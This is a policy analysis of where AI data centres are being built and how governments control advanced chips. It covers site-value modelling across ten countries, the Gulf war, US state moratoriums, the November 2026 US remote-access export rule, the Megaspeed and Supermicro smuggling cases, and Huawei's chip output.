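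Both governments have since moved to make it less useful for a company to change its legal seat. The American proposal would cover companies whose main business is in China or whose management a Chinese person or organisation can direct. China's Order No. 837 lets officials undo completed overseas deals, according to The Financial Express. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order also links investment reviews with export controls on technology and data.

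An American ban on investment might have little effect on China's leading laboratories. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese agencies told Moonshot and StepFun, another AI developer, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance in advance. Under a ban, American investors would also lose whatever private information and influence they get from owning a stake, including any chance to ask about safety.

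The proposal also has gaps. It would apply only above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). If a Chinese humanoid maker lists on a stock exchange, American investors who could not buy a private stake might still be able to buy its shares.

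## Forecasting where new data centres will settle

Much AI investment goes into data centres, which don't have to be near the laboratories that use them. Laboratories stay close to researchers and investors. Sieker (2025), in *Built for Purpose*, counted 36 models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by October 2025. American laboratories trained 28 of them, which Sieker attributes to plentiful capital, skilled people and close ties between universities and industry. A data centre needs few researchers but a lot of electricity, so developers look for places that can supply it soonest.

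One industrial cluster can control machines in many jurisdictions. From San Francisco, OpenAI runs models in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic uses an Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a 6,400-megawatt site under construction in Texas that would mostly serve Anthropic. A laboratory can also rent a whole campus, as OpenAI did in August, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

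How widely a laboratory can spread its work depends on the stage of development. Sieker explains that pre-training, when a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data, usually needs thousands of closely connected chips on one site. Later training through trial and feedback can take just as much compute, but both it and everyday use of the model can run across several sites. A rule that applied only to very large sites could miss this work.

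### What a data centre is worth in ten countries

Analysts can forecast where developers will build by estimating how much the same data centre would be worth in different countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, makes this comparison for Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. Its hypothetical site draws 100 megawatts and runs Nvidia's GB200 chips for a large technology company that pays for it out of its own profits.

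The model works in these steps:

1. Estimate the time to power, meaning the time from a data centre's approval to its first running chips. Allow another 12 months to reach full capacity.
2. Estimate 12 years of revenue. Each chip initially rents for $10 an hour and works 70 per cent of the time. Rents fall as better chips appear, and the owner replaces the chips every four years.
3. Subtract the cost of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes.
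4. Discount later income and costs by about 6 per cent a year, because money that arrives sooner is worth more.
5. Add a value for the business at the end of the 12 years, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

At those rates, a chip earns 10 × 0.70 × 730 hours, or about $5,100 a month. In the model, the whole site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, which implies just under 40,000 chips. The American site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

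| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Hot climate, which makes cooling harder | $60 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the cost of a one-year delay at about $550 million. Discounting alone would produce almost the same figure, since at 6% a year, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth $9.43 billion, a loss of about $570 million. The model therefore seems to include little besides the effect of discounting, and a laboratory that fell behind its competitors during that year could lose far more.

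Electricity costs less than 5 per cent of the American site's revenue, so it matters less than many governments assume. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of building a data centre, and their prices are similar everywhere, so cheap land or labour saves little.

Judging by these figures, a state that got a site running six months sooner could end its tax incentives in return and leave the developer about as well off. It could instead keep the incentives and require security inspections, which would probably cost far less than $353 million.

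### Why a year's delay changes the ranking

The estimated time to power varies almost twofold among the ten countries. The table gives the two fastest and three of the slower ones.

| Country | Months to first running chips | What affects the wait |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 | Officials can tell state-owned utilities to give AI priority |
| United States | 24 | Some states approve projects quickly and allow on-site gas turbines |
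| United Kingdom | 34 | Grid connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere |
| South Korea | 40 | Grid improvements often run late |
| Germany | 42 | The grid is among the most congested in Europe |

Each figure is the average for two approaches. A developer can run gas turbines on site until the grid connection is ready, or wait for the connection before opening. In the model, the first approach takes 18 months in the United States and the second takes 30. Turbines are only a partial solution because their electricity usually costs more and one of the largest manufacturers has sold out through 2028.

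The UAE ranks first, with a site worth 3.5 per cent more than the American one. The United States is second, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If American projects sped up by nine months, the United States would overtake the UAE. The ranking changes easily because the leading sites are close in value. A year's delay lowers the American site's value by about 5.5 per cent, so the Finnish, Canadian and Indian sites must all be within about 5.5 per cent of it.

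Differences in revenue could easily outweigh gaps that small. In the model, 5 per cent more revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to a site's value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume the same revenue everywhere, yet they found that cloud computing with an older generation of Nvidia chips cost 23 per cent more in South Korea. If South Korean revenue really were 23 per cent higher, the same ratio would add almost 40 per cent to the site's value, probably enough to put South Korea first despite its 40-month wait. (Those prices apply to running models, not training them.)

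The build times are also partly guesswork. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with 20 large projects, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They added five months to each average, partly because grid queues have grown. They had far fewer examples for other countries, and the UAE's figure depends heavily on one unfinished project. Even for Abilene, a well-documented site, the paper gives 13 months in one passage and about 16 in another. All the estimates leave out the early search for land and permits, which can take a long time.

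The model counts costs by year, which distorts some of its estimates. One extra month of delay can push the purchase of billions of dollars of chips into the following year, which makes the delay look cheaper. This is why a six-month delay costs $353 million in the model but a full-year delay costs only $543 million.

The model's finding that delay matters is more reliable than its exact ranking of countries. The model leaves out China and Saudi Arabia. It assumes a 100-megawatt site, a tenth the size of the largest data centre running in March 2026, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that most costs grow in proportion to size.

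The paper has the political aim of keeping most AI infrastructure in democracies. It recommends faster permits and grid connections, and cooperation between the United States and its allies. Its stated goal is to shift relative progress, not to speed up the build-out overall. Readers who do not share the political aim can still use the paper's arithmetic, but they may judge some delays differently, because a review could find a real danger while a queue full of speculative applications helps nobody. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that shorter reviews might miss environmental risks. They also point out that a government can inspect and tax a data centre on its own soil more easily than one abroad, even if a foreign company runs it.

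### War in the Gulf

The ranking that puts the UAE first does not account for the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline.

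Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat the war as a pair of separate scenarios.

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital costs | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value of the UAE site compared with the American one | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the long-war scenario, the UAE falls to sixth place, and even that ranking may assume too low an insurance premium. The paper cites a price of $5 million for $100 million of cover after the fighting began. An owner who insured the entire site at that 5 per cent rate would pay five times the premium assumed in that scenario, though prices may have fallen since.

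Construction in Abu Dhabi has held up better. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the campus in May 2025, so a 22-month build would end in March 2027. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders have finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and that the site is entering commissioning, the testing done before it opens. But this work began before the war, so it provides little evidence about whether investors would start a similar project now.

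Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the rest of the campus, and four of them said it would probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials were also considering air defences and underground buildings. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Dispersal would protect the chips from a single attack, but it would also make them harder to inspect, because an auditor would have to visit many sites to count them. Electricity may be another limit. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

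### Local votes in the United States

The model's 24-month figure for the United States assumes rules like those in Texas, which the state may soon change. In September Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits. In November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned to pause data-centre construction until Texas has new rules on property rights, power, water and air quality. Lawmakers have until their session closes in mid-2027 to write those rules. If they fail to agree, they will have to wait for the next regular session in 2029, unless the governor calls a special one.

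On the day Hinojosa won, voters across 10 states sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stanciuc reports. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

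Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres have about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. If all of that capacity had to wait an extra year and the rest went ahead on time, the average delay would be 0.45 × 12, or 5.4 months. That delay would reduce the value of a typical site by about 3 per cent, and it is well short of the full year that would drop the United States to fifth.

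Developers could also move to a more welcoming state, as they have often done. A local ban applies only within one town or county, so it is more likely to move a data centre to another state than to another country. Statewide moratoriums in several large states would be more likely to push projects abroad.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union wants more data centres but has few customers large enough to fill them. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed five "AI gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sieker reports that a €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the capital costs, which implies a total of about €60 billion. The Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest by June 2025. A year later, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it had delayed the formal call for proposals and nobody had started building any of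 them.

Five gigafactories of the minimum size would together have 500,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 per cent of the roughly 44 million deployed worldwide in mid-2026. Faster permits might get them built sooner but would not attract customers. Sieker argues that only leading AI laboratories need this much compute for frontier work, and Europe has just one, the French company Mistral, which has invested in its own data centres in France and Sweden.

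Sieker therefore recommends designing the gigafactories for many smaller users, such as start-ups, established companies and universities. That might make better use of public money, but it would give European governments little authority over frontier training, because the laboratories doing it would still be elsewhere.

### Early signs that capacity is moving

Announcements and grid applications are weak evidence of where data centres will open, because developers often apply in several places for the same project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that developers drop two-thirds of their requests for power when they have to pay. Actual spending and changes in the law are stronger evidence.

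| Early sign | What it may mean | Governance question |
|---|---|---|
| A developer pays for a grid connection or buys turbines | The site could open within a few years | Can the government attach safety conditions before it grants the permits? |
| A laboratory signs a lease | The future user is known | Can the host government demand answers from a tenant whose legal seat is abroad? |
| AI chips arrive at the site | The building is about to become usable compute | Which governments' licences apply, and who checks that the chips stay there? |
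| A state halts permits | Projects may move to a neighbouring state or abroad | Does the new host have inspectors who understand AI risks? |
| War insurance becomes dearer, or an owner splits up a campus | Capacity may leave or spread out | Who can count the chips at every site? |
| A public programme signs up a large customer | A subsidised site is more likely to open | What safety terms can the government require in return for its money? |
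| A laboratory spreads its training across several countries | No single site shows the full scale of the work | Which government can find out the total compute? |

These signs can conflict. In Abu Dhabi the first buildings are finished, but an article excerpted in *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (BenLurkin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not signed a lease there. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since made other agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Until a laboratory signs a lease, a regulator can identify who owns the machines but not which laboratory's models will run on them.

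## Controlling chips and rented computing

A government may be able to keep advanced chips out of a foreign data centre even if it cannot inspect the site. The United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2026 it extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, so exporters now have to find out who will use the chips as well as where they will be installed.

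### When an export control can work

Chip controls work best at a chokepoint, where a buyer refused by one seller has few others to turn to. The supply of AI chips has such a chokepoint because it depends heavily on Nvidia and TSMC. American rules reach TSMC's factories in Taiwan because they also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or software. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that provision still applies worldwide.

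American export controls also depend on other governments' cooperation. If Dutch and Japanese companies sold China their best chipmaking machines, Chinese factories could eventually make the chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell there. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes exemptions for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted similar controls. Some American senators would now rather compel cooperation, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

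The target must also be slow to find a substitute, or the control will only drive away the seller's customers. Finally, officials need a fair chance of noticing when chips are diverted. AI chips do worst on this last condition. A server commonly holds eight of them, and a recent Nvidia model costs about $40,000 per chip. The server works as well in Shenzhen as in Malaysia.

### From the 2022 rules to licences for China

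On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, announced the first broad controls on China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the rules covered civilian buyers because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" ties commercial AI companies so closely to the armed forces that controls on military buyers alone would have achieved little.

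Chipmakers soon found ways around the technical limits. The 2022 rules restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* notes that a manufacturer could understate that speed or sell chips with adjustable settings, and that developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) issued stricter rules. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that complied with them, and sold almost $18 billion worth to China before the United States required a licence for those sales too in April 2025.

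In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out worldwide licensing for advanced chips. This "AI Diffusion Rule" also introduced a control on the weights of some AI models. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

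The administration then loosened the controls on China itself. It lifted the H20 restrictions in July 2025, and China responded by restricting imports of the chip. In December the administration announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials used to refuse licences for such chips by default, and now they judge each application separately.

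Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that the company was restarting H200 production for Chinese customers (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) described the shipments as stuck in "regulatory limbo".

### What the November 2026 rule changed

Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. BIS had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in another country without breaking the rules that kept those chips out of China.

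The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision is an end-use control, meaning an export control triggered by what an item will be used for. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

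The rule defines "significant" as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000 across all the chips involved. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, so about 220 are enough.

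The threshold is low for a data centre, but it still allows some kinds of work. For 16-bit operations, 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A training run achieving 40 per cent of that rate would take almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, a level that at least 36 models had passed by October 2025. A Chinese company just under the limit would therefore struggle to train a large model from scratch, but it could adapt a finished model or run one for thousands of users.

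The rule adds together "linked data centers" that share resources and balance work as a single system, to stop customers from avoiding the limit by renting, for example, 700 H100s at each of ten sites. Ten sites that aren't linked could still each run a copy of the same model. Like the 2022 limits, the wording leaves room for legal and technical workarounds. Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

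The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers these five countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which chips end up somewhere unauthorised. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that they must file monthly reports to qualify. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the end-use control, subject to conditions.

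Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters because BIS has less control over chips already installed. An operator has much less reason to apply if it is content with its existing chips than if it hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation. BIS could also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

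The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not to the agency responsible for enforcing it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented.

The licence requirement may also miss chips rented out within the United States. It applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, and a chip in a Texas data centre may never be moved in any of these ways. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate, would give BIS clearer authority over the rental of computing power. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but considers the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow. The Carnegie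 Endowment (2026) notes that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving the United States such broad power over an international service.

### The end of the control on model weights

The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. That control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). It did not cover open-weight models. The government never enforced the control, so the repeal changes little in practice.

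The repeal removes a control that could have helped protect model weights from theft. A laboratory that wanted to store its weights in a data centre abroad might have had to apply for a licence, and the government could have made good security a condition. The control could not have stopped theft directly, because a thief would not apply for a licence. BIS can still set conditions when it licenses the chips at a foreign site, but this gives it no power over a laboratory that copies its weights to chips already there.

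### From where the chip stands to who owns the customer

The new rule matters most when the chips, the operator and the customer belong to different countries. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home, without any of the chips entering China.

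Suppose a Singaporean company that runs a data centre in Malaysia wants to buy 1,000 H100s and rent them all to the Singaporean subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou. Their combined TPP is 15.8 million, which is over the limit. Under the old approach, a supplier would have looked mainly at the buyer and the destination. The supplier now also has to trace the ownership of the buyer's customer back to Hangzhou. The table shows how the answer changes with the details.

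| New shipment of H100s | Licence because of the customer? | Licence because of the destination? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to a Singaporean operator in Malaysia, for a subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
| 700 to the same operator, for the same customer | No | Yes |
| 1,000 to the same operator, for an Indian company | No | Yes |
| 1,000 to an American operator in Malaysia, for a subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | No, if the exporter files the required reports |
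| 1,000 to an operator in Finland, for a subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | No |

The host jurisdiction is Malaysia in the first four rows, but American officials can decide each of those cases without Malaysia's agreement. They have this authority because the chips depend on American technology, wherever they are. The rule would therefore not apply to a Malaysian data centre full of Huawei chips unless those chips also depended on American technology.

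Tracing who controls a customer is harder than checking where chips are shipped. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including whether people in the embargoed countries control them directly or indirectly. A company can also move its headquarters, as Manus did when it left China for Singapore. If the move were genuine and no Chinese parent remained, the end-use control might no longer apply, even if the same engineers were doing the same work.

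The legal status of earlier rentals is also disputed. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about data centres that served Chinese companies before November as "significant but contestable assertions". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore have to defend a practice that BIS had told companies was outside its rules.

### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented computing power to Chinese companies, which was generally legal. US officials suspect that it also sent some of the chips to China, which would have been illegal. Legal renting is easily confused with smuggling because import records look the same in either case.

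The best public evidence against Megaspeed is that about 50,000 of the Nvidia chips it imported are unaccounted for. The company imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, valued Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion and described a web of owners who may have ties to China.

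The official response was slow. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, quoted by ABC News, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American agents visited the company's sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia.

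The case became a political crisis in November 2026. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Commerce Department had been late to act, and Donald Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to protect relations with China. Huang resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, but the company reinstated him within two weeks. On 3 December he told senators that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

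### How much smuggling goes unseen

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the two methods behind the group's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and its 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One starts with indictments and news investigations into chips that left legitimate supply chains. The other starts with the black market in China and multiplies the number of sellers by how much each one sells.

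The first method depends on how much smuggling becomes public. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. As a simplified example, suppose half of those chips reached China.

| Share of smuggling that becomes public | Estimated total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 150,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 190,000 |
| 25% | 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000 |
| 10% | 150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,500,000 |

Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI used 25 per cent as its middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two allegations, one about Megaspeed and one about employees of the American server maker Supermicro, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of cases, or 89 per cent. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro employees diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker, so Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none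 of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

The black-market method gives a higher middle estimate, 700,000 compared with 530,000 from the other method. Both roughly agree with earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk, but this agreement is less reassuring because the estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI borrowed part of its model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as its starting point.

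How well the controls work depends on which estimate in the range is correct. If China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchases and its own production, smuggled chips made up 19 per cent of its compute at the low end of the range, 35 per cent at the middle and 57 per cent at the high end. The controls are still slowing China down if smuggling supplies only a fifth of its compute, but at 57 per cent, smugglers would have supplied more than all legal sources combined.

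Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler might lie to Malaysian customs about a server's destination, but the Chinese importer would have little reason to hide the import, because selling these chips is legal in China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

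Adding that figure to the others could count some servers twice, because the Supermicro or Megaspeed allegations may include them. A gap in trade records also doesn't prove smuggling. Two countries may classify the same goods differently, and each may list a different trading partner for goods that pass through a third country. Some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips.

C4ADS traced individual shipments instead and found 50 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips in about six months. These records are better evidence that smuggling happens than of its scale, because they include only documents that named the chips openly.

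### Can Huawei make up the difference?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is a rough guide to how soon China could manage without Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6 per cent at the most favourable end of the estimate.

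Epoch AI worked out Huawei's production from the memory available for each model of chip, because high-bandwidth memory is what the company lacks most.

| Source of memory | Huawei chips it could supply in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled South Korean memory and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

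The total matches a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's plans, though the mix is uncertain. The stockpile will probably run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China's entire supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

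These figures compare the chips' specifications. Nvidia's better software probably makes the real gap wider for training, and SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed one of DeepSeek's models. But for work that depends on moving data quickly, Huawei's best 2026 chip may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. This assumes a price of $20,000 for the Huawei chip, which is a guess. The 4 per cent figure also covers only two companies, while China has other chip designers and other ways to get compute.

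Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's chips together provide 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute at the company's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. That is more than 100 times the limit in the November rule, but only 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI based its figure on company statements, the efficiency of the chips the site was likely to contain, and its power capacity, which was estimated from satellite images of the cooling equipment. The images cannot show which chips are inside, so the estimate would change if Epoch AI assumed the wrong chip model. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still well below what Colossus 2 has now.

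### Do the controls buy time or build a rival?

Supporters of the controls, including McGuire, argue that China can't replace Nvidia's chips soon, so every chip it fails to get slows Chinese laboratories. Black-market prices offer some support for this, since buyers would not pay extra for smuggled chips if they had good alternatives. In the two cases where Epoch AI found both the purchase and resale prices, smugglers resold chips for about 1.3 and 2.1 times what they had paid.

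Nvidia argues that export controls push its Chinese customers to Huawei. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that Huawei "has got China covered" if the restrictions continue, according to ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia's AI Empire?*. Nvidia stands to gain from selling more chips, but Huawei's expected sales growth is consistent with its argument. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

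The disagreement is largely about what limits Huawei. Huawei can't currently make enough chips, because it lacks memory and its manufacturing partner lacks the best equipment. Selling more Nvidia chips to China would probably do little to reduce Huawei's output in the next two years, since it could still sell nearly everything it made. If Huawei lacked customers instead, American controls would help it by removing the competition. Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period, because revenue pays for research and developers who have to use Huawei's chips will gradually improve the software for them. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease around 2028, when the quality of Huawei's chips will start to matter more.

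China's own policy also weakens the claim that American controls alone are building a rival chip industry. Beijing restricted H20 imports after Washington had allowed them again, which suggests that China wants its own industry even when it could buy American chips. It has to balance that aim against the needs of its AI developers, which Epoch AI expects to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

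Chip controls can also disrupt the supply of parts for American robots, because Beijing can retaliate. China cut off exports of rare earths and magnets during the trade dispute, and the US commerce secretary said that resuming some Nvidia sales had been necessary to get them back, according to SemiAnalysis. The current trade truce between the two countries ends on 10 January 2027, before the deadline for existing data centres to get licences.

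The November rule could set back the growth of Chinese companies' compute by a few months. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate that chips rented abroad provide 23 per cent of China's compute in 2026 and could provide 32 per cent in 2027. If Chinese companies lost all of the 23 per cent and replaced none of it, they would fall about three months behind, assuming their compute would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently did. Losing 32 per cent would set them back nearly five months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because some customers will get licences and others will find chips elsewhere.

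A delay of a few months could still be useful for safety. Chinese companies release the best open-weight models, so slowing them might delay public access to a model with a new ability to attack networks. But in early December, the best American open-weight model was only 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. Even if every Chinese developer stopped releasing weights, the public would wait less than three extra months. The delay would help only if someone used it, for example to repair the software that such a model could attack. The controls do not slow the American laboratories where the most capable models first appear.

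Moving this work from Malaysia to Horinger would also make it less safe, because American officials would have far less power over it. An operator in Malaysia can see how many chips a customer is using, report a suspicious workload and cut the customer off, and American officials can put pressure on that operator through its next order of chips. American policy is therefore odd, because it restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad but allows sales of the H200 to China case by case. The H200 is less capable than the newest chips in many foreign data centres, but American officials cannot switch it off once it is in China.

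The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips, and says that new controls would require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. Licences could help operators keep some ability to monitor customers and intervene. For example, BIS could let a Chinese company rent 5,000 chips if the operator reports large training runs and stops work that breaks the licence terms. If BIS refuses nearly every application, Chinese customers will have no reason to accept such conditions, and some may turn to smugglers or to operators that keep poor records.

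### The countries in between

Southeast Asian countries could lose much of their data-centre business under the November rule, although they are not its main target. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants. The figure would be 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. The known share exceeds 45 per cent in both Malaysia and Thailand. These are rough estimates based on known owners and leases, because there are no official data.

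Southeast Asian banks are also exposed. They provided 31 per cent, or about $15 billion, of the $48 billion in syndicated loans that data centres in the region have raised since 2023. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators, so some of the losses could fall on American investors. American cloud companies might gain, because they can import chips without the new destination licence and could take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. That would increase the share of the world's compute over which the US government can claim authority.

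Malaysia has been trying to satisfy the United States while keeping its data-centre business. In March 2025 its trade minister said that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had set up a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). Four days before BIS released the new rule, Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of advanced chips, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, predicted that the American restrictions would reduce demand for AI computing at new and existing sites in the region.

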